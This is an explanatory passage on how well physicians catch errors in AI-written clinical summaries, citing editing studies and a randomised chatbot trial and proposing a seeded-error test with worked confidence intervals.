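Reviewers catch many errors when they can compare a text with what they know. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. At that rate, a physician could review about 13 summaries an hour, so a company that expects 60 will probably get a much weaker check.

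The best counter-evidence comes from a randomised trial in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A program could hardly tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment, so the doctors apparently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, such a comparison would probably miss a doctor who accepts one wrong statement in 100 cases, and the trial did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

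In the invented service, the physician's screen could show the failed check and the pharmacy record first, and the model's summary only afterwards. The operator can easily test whether that helps by adding invented patients with known errors to the queue, as Leapfrog does for hospital software, and counting how many errors the physicians catch. Twenty such patients would not be enough. If the physicians caught 12 of the 20 errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If they caught 120 of 200, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%.
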